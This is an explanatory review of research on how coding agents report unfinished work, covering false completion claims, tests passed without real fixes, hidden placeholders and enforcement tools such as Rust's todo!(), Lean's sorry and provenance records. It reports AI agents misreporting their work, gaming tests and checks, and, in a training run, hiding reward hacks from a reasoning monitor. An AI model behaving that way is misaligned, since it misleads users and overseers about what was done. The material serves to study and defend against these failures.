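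The researchers also warn that if developers reward agents only for avoiding false claims, an agent can score well by claiming less. They propose testing graders on three reports of the same work: one that overstates it, one that describes it accurately and one that hedges too much. The grader should give the work the same score each time but score the accurate report highest. A grader that passed this test would still need a way to find the stand-in rate before it could mark down the second report in the table.

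### Claims of completion and admissions of failure

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared reports with records in a controlled setting where every agent had the same tasks. The benchmark asks a coding agent to build or improve another agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. In ten of the 25 tasks the coding agent starts from nothing, in ten it adds features to an existing product, and in five it tries to raise a working agent's score. The coding agent can test its work on a few sample cases, and the benchmark then runs the finished product on cases the coding agent has not seen.

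The main experiment used five models in the Codex harness, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The products they built from scratch scored an average of 11.2 out of 100. Wang and colleagues checked the final reports against the agents' logs, files and test feedback, which contradicted 6 of 42 reports on new products and 3 of 19 on attempts to raise a score. All nine contradicted reports claimed completion. They found no contradictions in the reports that admitted partial failure.

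The count of nine understates how often a claim of completion was wrong, because Wang and colleagues counted a report only if the agent's own records contradicted it. Eleven of the runs that built a new product ended with a score of at least 90 on the sample cases, but those products averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. If an agent reported success after such a run, its records supported the claim even though its product mostly did not work.

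Some of the software that agents built also made false reports. One coding agent extended OpenWiki, a tool that writes documentation. The extended version left four of its five required types of output empty on every unseen case, yet reported each run as complete. A user would have had to distrust both the coding agent's report and the tool's.

#### Why passing tests do not settle it

An agent may say it has finished because its tests passed, without knowing why they passed. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) traced this in repairs by two fairly small open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Devstral Small 2.

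In one task, a program's `flush()` command did nothing, when it should have sent waiting text to the screen immediately. Qwen left the command as it was and made the program flush after every piece of text instead. The official test passed because it checked only whether a flush had happened at some point, and Qwen claimed to have fixed the bug. The command still did nothing, and the change broke the program for outputs that can't flush.

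In another task, Devstral's edit broke a function that the test program needed to start, so neither of the two requested sets of tests ran, but the agent still reported the bug as fixed. Three attempts by Qwen on the same bug also stopped the tests from starting, but they ended without a claim of success.

Gao also gave two models records of finished checks and asked them to interpret the results. All 122 verdicts they gave were correct, but 16 of the responses misstated facts from the records, and another 11 had the facts right but drew a broader conclusion than the records supported.

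#### What a reader can infer

The contrast in *AgentSWE* arises partly because a single failing part makes a report of "everything works" false and a report of "some parts still fail" true. Since most of these products did badly, an admission of partial failure was almost bound to be true.

The sample is also small. Suppose 20 of the 61 reports had admitted partial failure. Even if 14% of such admissions were wrong in general, a sample of 20 would contain no wrong ones about one time in 20. We therefore can't conclude that admissions are always accurate.

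A user can reasonably accept and act on an agent's report that the dollar rate is a stand-in, but should check a report that the shop is finished. The nine contradicted reports were 15% of all 61, and a larger share of those that claimed completion.

An admission is good evidence only about what it names. An agent that says the exchange rate is provisional may have failed to mention that the timeout is too, and its honesty about one value could make the user less careful with the rest. A vague admission such as "some details may need adjusting" is much less useful, even though nothing in the records will ever show it to be false.

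### When silence stops being informative

In many reports, the agent neither admits a problem nor claims that everything is final. How much a user can conclude from such a report depends on how likely the agent was to mention a stand-in if there was one, and training can change that likelihood.

Developers train models partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A model may learn to score well without doing the task, for example by copying expected answers from the tests. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

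*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes what happened when Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes. They come from a small training run that was not part of Gemini 4 Argon or any other production model.

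| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that go with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model reduced the penalty by writing about its shortcuts less, rather than by taking fewer of them. In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty is a more likely cause of the decline than training in general. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

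Anyone who watched only the reasoning would have thought that the model was improving. If it produced 100 hacks at the start, and the 26% rise in telltale features means 26% more hacks, it would have produced 126 in the same number of tasks at the end. The number of hacks it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46.

#### How much a silent report is worth

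The same reasoning applies to a report that does not mention any stand-ins. Let *p* be the chance that the work contains one, judged before reading the report, and let *s* be the chance that the agent would leave it out. If the agent never reports a stand-in that does not exist, the chance that a silent report hides one is

P = p × s / (p × s + 1 − p)

Suppose 30% of an agent's patches contain a stand-in. Borrowing the rates from Google's training run for illustration gives these results:

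| Chance that the agent leaves it out | Chance that a silent report hides one |
|---|---|
| 11.2% | 4.6% |
| 36.4% | 13.5% |
| 100% | 30% |

With the rate from the start of training, a report that mentions no stand-ins is fairly reassuring, but with the rate from the end, the same report is about three times as likely to have left one out. If the agent never mentions stand-ins, such a report gives the user no evidence either way, and the probability of a stand-in stays at the original 30%.

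Google's result is about reasoning and shortcuts, not closing reports and placeholders. It may still understate the problem for reports, because graders normally do see them. Tang and colleagues suspect that training already rewards correct code and confident completion more than honest reporting, which is harder to measure. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* raises the same concern about its own checking procedure, because an agent trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it.

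Models may also differ in how well they can keep a subject out of their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all current models on CoTControl, which tests how far a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. If an agent can easily leave out its doubts about a value, their absence is weaker evidence that it had none.

None of these studies measures *s* for provisional values. To measure it, researchers would need sessions where they already know where the stand-ins are, so they could count how many the closing report leaves out. The research benchmarks come closest, since some compared invented results with what the agent disclosed, but an unconfirmed timeout is much easier to leave out of a report than a made-up finding.

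## Markers that compilers, tests and harnesses can enforce

A user who reads only the closing report will not learn about a stand-in that the agent left out of it. Some markers work without the report, because the program stops or the build fails for as long as they are there. Here are two ways to leave the shop's exchange rate unfinished:

```python
# A comment: the shop runs and charges 1.10
EUR_TO_USD = 1.10  # TODO: use live rate

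# An enforced marker: the first conversion stops with an error
def eur_to_usd():
    raise NotImplementedError("connect the live rate service")
```

Python ignores the comment, so the first version behaves the same with or without it. The second version has no stand-in number that someone could forget to replace, but the agent can't test the rest of the conversion until it has a rate, which is why it originally wrote a stand-in.

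### Stubs that fail when the program reaches them

The programming language Rust has a built-in marker of this kind, `todo!()`:

```rust
fn eur_to_usd() -> f64 {
    todo!("connect the live rate service")
}
```

The first line declares that the function returns a decimal number. The compiler accepts the function even though it never returns one, so the agent can write and compile the code that calls it. According to Rust's *Macro todo*, the program always stops with the message "not yet implemented" if it reaches the marker.

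The marker has no effect if the program never reaches it. The documentation's example has two unfinished functions but runs normally because it calls neither. If none of the shop's tests converts a price to dollars, the marker could ship and stop the program for the first American customer.

A build check can find markers that the tests never reach. Clippy, Rust's standard code checker, has a rule against `todo!()` in production code. Its documentation, reproduced in Klocwork's *RS.CLIPPY.TODO*, suggests finishing the code or changing the marker to `unimplemented!()`, so an agent could satisfy the rule by changing one word. `unimplemented!()` also stops the program but doesn't imply that anyone plans to finish the work.

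A small Rust package, described in docs.rs' *todo 0.3.0*, has a `TODO!` marker that allows type-checking and tests but prevents anyone from compiling the release version. This suits provisional values well, since a stand-in is useful during development and does harm only after release. A Python project could write something similar:

```python
import os

def provisional(value, reason):
    if os.environ.get("SHOP_MODE") == "release":
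        raise RuntimeError(f"Unconfirmed value: {reason}")
    return value

RATE_TIMEOUT = provisional(30, "guess, ask the user")
```

During development, the timeout is 30 as before. In release mode, the shop stops with an error as soon as it loads this file.

### Typed holes

A *typed hole* is a gap that the compiler recognizes as a gap, so that it can check the rest of the program around it. In the language Haskell, a name that starts with an underscore and has no definition is a hole:

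```haskell
taxRate :: Double
taxRate = 0.20

eurToUsd :: Double
eurToUsd = _rate
```

GHC's *Typed Holes* explains that GHC, the main Haskell compiler, normally stops at a hole and reports what type of value belongs there, in this case a `Double` (a decimal number). GHC also lists existing values that would fit, which here would include `taxRate`. An agent that accepted that suggestion would sell a euro for 20 cents, and the type check would allow it because it rules out text but not a wrong number.

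GHC has an option that turns the error into a warning and stops the program only if it reaches the hole. A second option hides the warning, so with both on, the build gives no sign that anything is missing.

Other systems let the program run even when part of it is missing. In Hazel, a programming environment described in *Live Functional Programming with Typed Holes* (2018), evaluation continues around a hole, so the price of a 100-euro order might come out as "100 × the missing rate". *Generative Compilation* (2026) uses placeholders made from ordinary Rust code to let a compiler check a program while a model is still writing it. They stand for code the model hasn't written yet, so they don't mark guesses in the finished program.

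Marron (2026), in *Toward an Agentic Infused Software Ecosystem*, argues that agents need holes as a regular part of the language because TODO comments and issue trackers are only ad hoc substitutes. In Marron's language, Bosque, a hole can include a description, a condition that the result must satisfy, and a pointer to examples. Marron and Barr (2026), in *A-JIT*, apply this to a function that converts weather forecasts to metric units. The developer leaves the body as a hole but requires that zero rainfall become "none", so the compiler can distinguish the settled decision from the unfinished code.

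When a program reaches such a hole, Marron and Barr's proposed system looks for a saved example with the same input. If it finds none, a model can generate a result or write the missing code, and the system can ask the user when several results seem plausible. The saved results later guide the permanent code. This could turn a guess into evidence, because if the model supplied 1.10 for one conversion, the permanent code would have to reproduce it. The paper presents a design without experiments, so we don't know how often this would happen.

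### Lean's `sorry`

Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Someone who does not have a proof yet can write `sorry` in its place:

```lean
theorem stub : 2 = 5 := sorry
theorem reversed : 5 = 2 := stub.symm

#print axioms reversed
-- 'reversed' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

Lean accepts the first theorem, although it is false, and warns that it uses `sorry`. The second theorem gets no warning because its own proof is complete. According to the Lean reference manual, the editor still shows the usual check marks for a proved theorem. But `#print axioms` lists every unproved assumption behind a theorem, including those inherited from other theorems. Lean's *Axioms* explains that `sorryAx`, the assumption behind `sorry`, can prove anything. A project can also store the expected list of assumptions in its code, so that the build fails if a new one appears.

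The provisional status therefore spreads from the placeholder to everything that depends on it. Neither `todo!()` nor a comment can spread it this way. An equivalent for the shop would list every price, report and test that relies on 1.10, including the test that expects 110 dollars.

A proof containing `sorry` still compiles, so harnesses for proof-writing agents add their own checks. *SorryDB* (2026), a benchmark of unfinished proofs from real projects, requires the number of `sorry` markers to fall by exactly one and the remaining markers to stand for the same statements as before. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) lets its agents use `sorry` while they work, but counts a run as solved only if the final proof has no `sorry` and no new axioms, and the theorem's statement is unchanged.

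The warning has failed to appear at least once. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that let incomplete proofs through without the warning. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had this problem.

#### When the gap moves elsewhere

In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (2026), Lu, Deng and colleagues used agents to write 126,367 lines of Lean for a theorem about quantum computing. On April 29, the project contained only one `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, but 114 of its 283 target statements were still unfinished.

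Some of the missing steps had become assumptions. An agent that could not construct an object could prove a theorem that begins "suppose such an object exists". The theorem compiles without a `sorry`, but whoever uses it must still construct the object. In another case, a formula that needed a proof had become a definition, which made it true automatically. An agent could make a similar change in the shop's code by replacing the marked constant with a default argument, as in `def convert(amount, rate=1.10)`.

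When Lu and colleagues had the agents restore the intended statements, the number of `sorry` markers rose from one to ten, so the higher count was a sign of progress. The agents closed the last `sorry` on May 23. Lu and colleagues also added a scanner that looks for names typical of unproved assumptions, and later made it block changes. When run on old versions of the project, it flagged 63 declarations on May 6 and none from May 11, the day it was added to the automatic checks. The scanner checks only names, so an assumption with an innocent name could still pass, and reviewers continued to read the mathematics.

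#### How agents respond to the marker

Agents seem strongly drawn to explicit markers. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (Gyevnár and DeDeo, 2026) replayed the histories of nine Lean projects and repeatedly asked agents running Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 to take the next step. Depending on the model, 59% to 92% of the definitions the agents modified contained a `sorry`, compared with 19% of those the human mathematicians modified.

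Google's agents, by contrast, ignored most TODO comments, but they already had another task, while these agents had to find their own. An enforced marker could help an agent in a later session find the shop's provisional values, but the agent might then overlook the unmarked ones.

Human mathematicians also use `sorry` to postpone a decision, but Gyevnár and DeDeo conclude that agents read it as a request to fill the gap. An agent that finds `provisional(30, "guess, ask the user")` might likewise replace the guess with another instead of asking the user.

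### Build checks and ways around them

A team can also give ordinary comments some force by making the build fail if the code contains the word TODO. A milder version adds a date:

```python
RATE_TIMEOUT = 30  # TODO [2026-12-31]: confirm with the user
```

A checker that reads the date allows the comment until the end of December and then fails the build. By that time, the agent that runs into the failure may be working on something else, and the quickest fix is to change the date or delete the comment:

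```python
RATE_TIMEOUT = 30
```

The build passes again, but the guess is still there and the only record of it is gone. A check that penalizes markers may therefore reduce markers more than guesses, much as Google's accidental penalty made a model mention its shortcuts less often.

A user in a Lean community discussion (2024) ran into the same conflict. The user wanted any warning to fail the build but had many deliberate `sorry` markers in the project, and so suggested a setting to turn off `sorry` warnings.

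A harness could make markers harder to delete by comparing the code before and after each change. If a timeout goes from `provisional(30, ...)` to a plain `30`, the marker is gone but the value is the same, so the harness can require the user to confirm the change. This simple comparison would miss an agent that also changed the value to 45, or one that never marked the timeout.

Scans for dummy credentials look for the value itself, so they don't depend on the agent's honesty. A scan can reject known dummies such as "supersecretkey", but it will miss "abc123" if nobody has listed it, as well as any made-up key that looks random. Xie's VibeGuard, which skips obvious placeholders, correctly blocked seven of its eight test projects and correctly passed the other. Xie built those projects with known problems for the scanner to find, so the result doesn't show how well it would do on ordinary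 code.

For the shop's key, it is safer to have no default:

```python
RATE_API_KEY = os.environ["RATE_API_KEY"]
```

This line reads the key from a private setting and stops the program if the setting does not exist. Provisional numbers are harder to scan for because a value like 30 is also a normal timeout. Comparing the numbers in a patch with those in its tests can reveal answers copied from the tests, but not guesses.

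### A warning compared with enforcement

An agent may use a value even when it knows the value is suspect. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi tested this in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), using data that agents get through APIs, the interfaces through which one program requests data from another. In a *silent API failure*, the API ignores part of a request but returns a normal-looking answer. They found such failures in 11 of 15 public research APIs. In the worst case, a misspelled filter produced a count 691 times too large.

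In the main experiment, agents had to report how many of 400 catalog records met two or three conditions, such as being a tumor sample and having passed quality control. The catalog returned only a number. In the faulty runs, it ignored or misread part of the request, and repeating the query did not fix this. Seven open models each attempted 36 tasks twice under each of six faults.

The harness could detect these faults with simple arithmetic. If *N* is the count that the catalog returns, then

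N(tumor, passed) + N(tumor, not passed) = N(tumor)

Suppose there are 120 tumor samples and the catalog ignores the quality-control condition. It returns 120 for both counts on the left, so they add up to 240 instead of 120.

| What the harness did after a failed check | Wrong answers with a fault (lowest to highest model) | Correct answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no check) | 74.0% (32–87%) | 84.9% |
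| Warned the agent | 70.1% (19–87%) | 86.3% |
| Warned the agent, and the prompt allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% (0–59%) | 83.5% |
| Withheld the number | 1.7% (0–4%) | 84.9% |

The agents noticed the warnings, but with an earlier version of the check they still reported the suspect number in 64.4% of the runs with a warning. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 in fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning, which would have given a careful reader some reason for doubt.

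Allowing the models to give no number greatly reduced wrong answers, but only when combined with the warning. With permission but no check, 73.3% of the answers were wrong. The models apparently needed both a specific reason to doubt the number and an acceptable alternative to reporting it. Even with both, one model was wrong in 59% of its faulty runs.

The evidence mattered for enforcement too. A second model judged each result, and the harness blocked whatever it flagged. When the judge couldn't see the arithmetic, 70.8% of the answers were still wrong, compared with 6.1% when it could.

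#### What withholding involved

After a failed check, the harness repeated the query once. If the result failed again, it removed the number and told the agent to try another query or answer that the count could not be determined. The harness rejected any answer with a count that had not passed the check. After two rejections, it submitted "cannot be determined" on the agent's behalf. The outcome therefore depended much less on the model's judgment.

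Hiding the number was an important part of this. In a variant that also accepted only checked counts but left the suspect number visible, 8.8% of answers were wrong, as were 24.8% of the worst model's. About half of those errors came from agents that kept trying other queries until one passed the check, then reported its count.

Dip and colleagues later added three stronger models. The table shows their wrong answers under the same faults.

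| Model | No check | Warning | Warning and permission | Number withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

A warning was nearly enough for Sol but did little for the other two models. It also lowered the three models' average accuracy on fault-free tasks from 92.1% to 71.8%, or to 78.7% with permission added. With withholding, average accuracy on those tasks was 98.1%. When the models had to run the arithmetic themselves, they gave few wrong answers but solved only 20.4% of the fault-free tasks, probably because they mostly declined to answer.

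#### The cost of withholding

Withholding prevents wrong answers mostly by leading models to give no answer. In 95.8% of their faulty runs, the open models reported that the count could not be determined, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%.

The check also misses faults that leave the arithmetic consistent. Dip and colleagues tested it without a model on six new kinds of fault, and it reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%. A version that tried to repair the count gave more correct answers, but it also labelled 49 wrong ones as verified. This is worse than leaving a guess unlabelled, because the label gives the user a reason not to check it.

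On nine real APIs with a small error in their documentation, the open models' wrong answers fell from 89.8% to 21.3%. Most of that gain came from the harness rejecting any request that used a filter name missing from the API's published list. This check is simpler than the arithmetic and did just as well on its own.

### From tool results to values in code

These results apply directly to values that enter the code from a tool. If the exchange-rate service returned the rate for pounds instead of the requested currency, a harness that detected the fault and withheld the rate would keep it out of `currency.py`.

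A guessed timeout of 30 is different because it causes no arithmetic error. The harness has nothing it can query to find out that 30 is a guess, so either the agent must mark the value or the harness must be able to trace it to the user's request. A second model reviewing the code without that marker or trace may do little better than the judge that could not see the arithmetic.

Permission to say that a value is unknown seems likely to carry over well to coding tasks. A prompt that tells an agent to "choose a reasonable implementation" gives it no equivalent of "cannot be determined". A developer could tell the agent that a task counts as complete if it marks unknown values with `provisional()` and lists them in its report. Dip and colleagues did not test coding tasks, so the size of the benefit is unknown, and the wide range between models in their results suggests it would vary by model.

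Enforcement is harder to transfer to coding. The harness in the catalog tasks accepted a number only if it had passed a check, whereas a compiler accepts any plain number. An agent that cannot release `provisional(30, ...)` can write `30` instead, much as the catalog agents searched for a query that would pass. To match the catalog harness, a coding harness would have to reject every new constant without a known source, which would require written records of where values came from. It would also block many acceptable guesses. A guessed timeout is often good enough, whereas the counts that the catalog harness withheld were mostly wrong.

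### Which values the markers catch in the shop

The table compares an enforced marker for each of the shop's values with what happens if the agent writes the plain value.

| Value | Suitable marker | When it takes effect | If the agent writes the plain value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate, 1.10 | `provisional()`, a typed hole or an unfinished function | At release, during compilation or at the first conversion | None of these checks finds it |
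| Timeout, 30 | `provisional()` | At release | None of these checks finds it |
| API key, "abc123" | A private setting with no default | When the shop starts without a key | A scan finds it if "abc123" is on its list |
| Forced currency, USD | `provisional()` | At release | A build rule finds it if someone has banned `FORCE_CURRENCY` |
| Tax rate, 0.20 | None, because the user stated it | Never | It passes, as it should |
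| Order of 100 euros | None, because it belongs in the tests | Never | It passes, as it should |

For the exchange rate, `provisional(1.10, "stand-in, use live rate")` is probably the best choice, because the agent can keep testing conversions while the release stays blocked. An unfinished function is safer if the agent doesn't need a number yet.

Lean's reference manual warns that Lean can confirm that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement someone intended. A similar limit applies to all of these devices. Once an agent replaces `provisional(30, ...)` with `45`, for example, the release check passes whether the 45 came from the user, a measurement or another guess.

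## Records of assumptions and sources kept beside the code

A harness can reject constants of unknown origin only if something records where each constant came from. Code comments are a poor substitute for that record. *AssumptionMiner* reports that a tool that read only the comments in 180 short AI-written programs identified almost none of the assumptions behind the code. Several recent proposals therefore keep the record beside the code or in the agent's notes.

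### Listing the assumptions in finished code

*AssumptionMiner* produces a list of assumptions along with each program, in four steps:

1. **Write the code.** A model writes a program from the user's request as usual.
2. **List the assumptions.** A second prompt contains the request and the finished code. It tells the model to list every design decision that the request does not require, with a realistic alternative for each.
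3. **Link each assumption to the code.** An ordinary program searches the code for words from the assumption's description and alternatives. It looks only at the kinds of statement that suit the category of assumption, and narrows long matches to the relevant lines.
4. **Revise.** The developer can rewrite an assumption or pick an alternative. The model then receives the old and new assumption, the linked lines and five lines on either side, and rewrites only that part.

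Here is what a record for the shop's timeout might contain:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| ID | A2 |
| Category | Error policy |
| Description | The shop waits 30 seconds for the rate service |
| Rationale | 30 seconds is a common timeout |
| Alternatives | 10 seconds; 60 seconds |
| Code reference | `shop/currency.py`, line 3 |
| Confidence | 0.9 |
| Severity | Medium |

The other categories are input validation, data format, data storage, performance and security. The confidence is the model's estimate of how likely it is that the code makes this assumption, and it doesn't measure whether 30 is a good choice. The published format also has no field for whether anyone has confirmed the assumption.

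The second step can identify the timeout as an assumption because the request never mentions one, so the agent doesn't need to remember that it guessed. In a long session, however, the request is the whole conversation. If compaction has removed the message in which the user asked for a 30-second timeout, this step will list a settled value as an assumption.

The evaluation compared the lists with 676 reference assumptions. GPT-4o wrote these, and two developers checked the ones for 30 of the 180 tasks. The evaluation used the F1 score, which combines the share of reference assumptions that the system found with the share of its list that was right. The best combination of open models scored 0.816 when only the category had to match, but 0.662 when the record had to describe the same decision. These models are well behind today's best, but the programs were only about 11 lines long, and a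 change across a large repository would probably be harder.

Finding the right lines was also difficult. On the human-checked tasks, 57% of the links overlapped well enough with the correct lines, compared with 61% for a plain keyword search.

The evaluation tested revisions by using a script to change one assumption in each program. *AssumptionMiner* altered less code than the other methods, but only 83.3% of its revised programs compiled, compared with 100% for the others. Most failures happened because changing one assumption undermined another. In one case, the program switched to a new way of scrambling passwords but kept a check written for the old one. The evaluation did not test whether the revised programs did what the new assumption required.

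### Linking conclusions to evidence

A list made from finished code can't show what the agent has learned along the way. Zheng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents*, replace the agent's growing history with structured notes. In the shop, these might contain:

- **Constraints**, which should stay fixed: "the tax rate is 20%".
- **Facts**, which the agent treats as established: "the rate service returns text".
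- **Hypotheses**, which it may revise: "the service responds within 30 seconds".
- **Work items**, which are open, blocked or completed: "connect the live rates".

At each step, the model writes its next command and any changes to the notes. A program called the controller applies the changes and stores every command with its output in an archive, under a step number. Facts, hypotheses and work items can cite these numbers. Output drops out of the prompt once the model has dealt with it, but stays in the archive. If a test fails later, or the model reopens a completed work item, the controller can bring back the output that supported the earlier conclusion.

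Zheng and colleagues ran a DeepSeek model three times on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The model solved 86.9% of them when the controller could bring back evidence for completed work, and 80.0% when the controller could bring back evidence only for current entries, with about the same token use. An agent that kept its full history solved 68.0% and used about eight times as many tokens. The best competing method solved 83.8%, and the difference between that and 86.9% could be due to chance.

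The labels alone may not have helped much. In a single run, an agent with the structured notes and its recent history solved 81.3% of the tasks, while one with only its recent history solved 84.0%. The benefit seems to come from the agent being able to return to the evidence.

Zheng and colleagues also warn that the labels organize the agent's notes but don't guarantee that they are true. The controller checks that a cited step exists and, for some changes, that it is the right kind of step, but not that its output supports the claim. An agent that guessed a timeout of 30, wrote it in `currency.py`, and later read it back could therefore cite that reading step as evidence and record the timeout as a fact.

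The method also depends on something prompting the agent to look back. The stand-in exchange rate breaks no test, so nothing would prompt the controller to bring back the step where the agent made it up.

### Binding each number to its origin

Laboratories have a similar problem with measurements. In *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*, Penkov and Shen (2026) examined a notebook system that stored numbers and instrument files side by side without recording which file each number came from. They traced the 26 numbers stored in six studies that people had entered by hand. Thirteen matched the values that the notebook's software extracted from the attached files, four differed, and the software found no value for the other nine in any attached file.

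In one study, the notebook listed a hardness of 14.1 gigapascals, but the software later read 8.97 from the file. Readers could not tell from the notebook whether the file, the software or the choice of measurements had changed.

Penkov and Shen redesigned the system so that every number has one of four kinds of source:

| Source | What the system records |
|---|---|
| Reader | The file, the program that extracted the number, and that program's version |
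| Derived | The formula, its version and the numbers that went into it |
| Manual | That a person entered the number directly |
| Unknown | That the number has no recorded source |

If someone edits a Reader value, the system changes the value's source to Manual. If a derived number has a Manual or Unknown input, the system marks it as not fully reproducible, much as Lean traces `sorry` through every theorem that relies on it. An automatic check repeats each extraction and calculation and flags any number that has changed.

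Agents then recorded two new studies with 46 numbers, and the check flagged none of them. But their instructions required every number to come from a file or a formula, so this doesn't show that agents would record sources without being told to.

A number whose source is fully recorded can still depend on a questionable choice. The measured thickness of one coating ranged from 230 to 770 nanometres, depending on which two areas of the surface the software compared. The notebook saved the chosen areas and could reproduce the result exactly, but those areas could still have been the wrong ones to compare.

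In code, too, a value's source does not determine whether the value is provisional or settled. The 20% tax rate would be labelled Manual and would be settled. An exchange rate that an agent fetched today from the live service and pasted into the code would have an excellent source but still be provisional, because the rate will be different tomorrow.

The Unknown category may be the most useful part for coding agents. A plain `RATE_TIMEOUT = 30` normally looks settled, but under this rule it would count as unknown until someone gave a source.

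### Records for two of the shop's values

A record for the shop could combine the alternatives from *AssumptionMiner*, the links to evidence from Zheng and colleagues and the sources from Penkov and Shen. When the agent guesses the timeout, it writes:

```yaml
name: RATE_TIMEOUT
value: 30
status: provisional
source: agent's guess, step 12
alternatives: 10, 60
settle_by: ask the user or measure the service
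```

The agent mentions the guess in its report, and the user approves it. The code stays the same, but the record changes:

```yaml
name: RATE_TIMEOUT
value: 30
status: settled
source: user, message 4, "30 seconds is fine"
valid_while: the shop uses the current rate service
history: agent's guess, step 12
```

If the shop later changes its rate service, the `valid_while` line gives the next agent a reason to ask again.

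The exchange rate starts in a similar way:

```yaml
name: EUR_TO_USD
value: 1.10
status: provisional
source: agent's stand-in, step 9
settle_by: replace with get_rate()
used_by: convert(), the test that expects 110 dollars
```

The user's approval would not settle this one, because the shop needs live rates. The agent has to replace the value and confirm that the replacement works:

```yaml
name: EUR_TO_USD
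value: none, constant deleted
status: replaced by get_rate()
evidence:
  - step 41, search finds no 1.10 left in the shop's code
  - step 43, at a test rate of 1.25, 100 euros gives 125 dollars
history: agent's stand-in, step 9
```

The `used_by` line points the agent to the test that expects 110 dollars, so the agent updates the test instead of restoring the old rate. The search at step 41 would also find a fallback such as `rates.get("USD", 1.10)`.

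The harness, rather than the agent, should fill in the message and step numbers and copy the user's words. Otherwise the agent could cite an approval that the user never gave.

### Keeping provisional work apart until review

Some systems keep provisional material out of the finished work until it passes review. *SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) does this for workflows that web agents save and reuse, such as the steps for creating an issue on GitLab, a site for managing code.

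Each workflow is provisional, released or retired. While an agent works, its new routines and repairs go into a temporary memory. A separate maintenance process tests them against records of past tasks, and only changes that pass enter the permanent collection. Checks called gates also run before and after the steps of a workflow. If a saved piece of code fails its gates, the agent follows written instructions for that step instead.

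The system succeeded on 53.7% of 812 web tasks, compared with 49.8% for the next best method. When El Hattami and colleagues reran its successful tasks three times, 91.7% still worked, compared with 76.2% for the next best. On a harder subset, removing the gates raised the share of updates that broke something from 3.3% to 18.6%.

This is fairly good evidence that reviewing changes before release protects work that already succeeds. But the review consists of automatic tests, so a workflow with a guessed 30-second timeout would be released if it passed them.

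#### Open questions in specifications

In *spec-driven development*, the agent works from a written specification that the user can correct before the agent writes any code. According to GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI*, a vague prompt forces the model to guess at potentially thousands of requirements, and users often discover the wrong guesses late.

GitHub's toolkit Spec Kit marks open questions with `NEEDS CLARIFICATION`. The *Spec Kit + Claude Code Usage Guide* limits each specification to three markers, so the agent would have to settle a fourth question some other way. Spec Kit also has a command that, according to Mintlify, asks the user at most five questions per session and leaves low-impact details for the planning stage. Under the instructions in skills.sh's *speckit-clarify*, this command comes before planning, but the user can skip it after a warning.

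The limits keep the number of questions manageable. They also mean that the specification will probably omit a guessed timeout, which looks like a minor detail.

In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) studied a stricter process that they had designed for Claude Code and used in seven of their own projects. Each planning document has a status field, which the agent may advance only after the user approves the document in words. Specifications include a table where the agent must support every technical claim with a source it has opened. A second agent then reviews each document against a fixed list of defects.

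The reviewer reported 75 problems serious enough to block the work. Fifteen involved a technical claim without proof, and three involved an empty field or a placeholder. Nobody checked how many of these were real defects or compared the results with projects that lacked the process.

Recording a problem did not ensure that anyone fixed it. In a project to revise a book, the agent noted in the log during four separate tasks that the text never referred to two of the figures. Nobody acted until the authors noticed the problem while reading the chapter.

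### Training an agent to commit or abstain

These records are only as reliable as the agent's judgment of what it knows. In *ANTE*, Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026) train a narrower form of that judgment, predicting what the agent's next command will do. Before each command, the model writes a one-sentence summary of the situation, a forecast of whether the check will pass and the command will run cleanly, and either TRUST or ABSTAIN. The harness then runs the command and compares the result with the forecast.

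A correct forecast marked TRUST earns a reward *α*, and a wrong one costs *γ*. If the forecast has a probability *p* of being correct, the expected reward for trusting it is

pα − (1 − p)γ

Ge and colleagues choose a target accuracy *q* and set γ = αq / (1 − q), which makes the expected reward positive only when *p* is greater than *q*. With a target of 80%, for example, the penalty for a wrong forecast is four times the reward for a correct one. Abstaining also carries a fixed penalty, so the model can't avoid penalties by always abstaining.

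Qwen3-32B solved 57.2% of SWE-bench Verified when trained with the forecasts, compared with 51.0% when trained without them. During training with the forecasts, the share of correct forecasts about checks rose from 44% to 69%.

The forecasts can be used for training because running the command shows whether they were right. With the stand-in rate of 1.10 in the code, the agent could correctly forecast that the test expecting 110 dollars will pass without learning whether the rate is final. The summary of what the agent has established would be the natural place to record whether the rate is final, but the training doesn't reward the summary because nothing checks it. Training an agent to judge whether a value such as its timeout is settled would require another source of answers, such as users who approve or reject its guesses.

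### What the records cost

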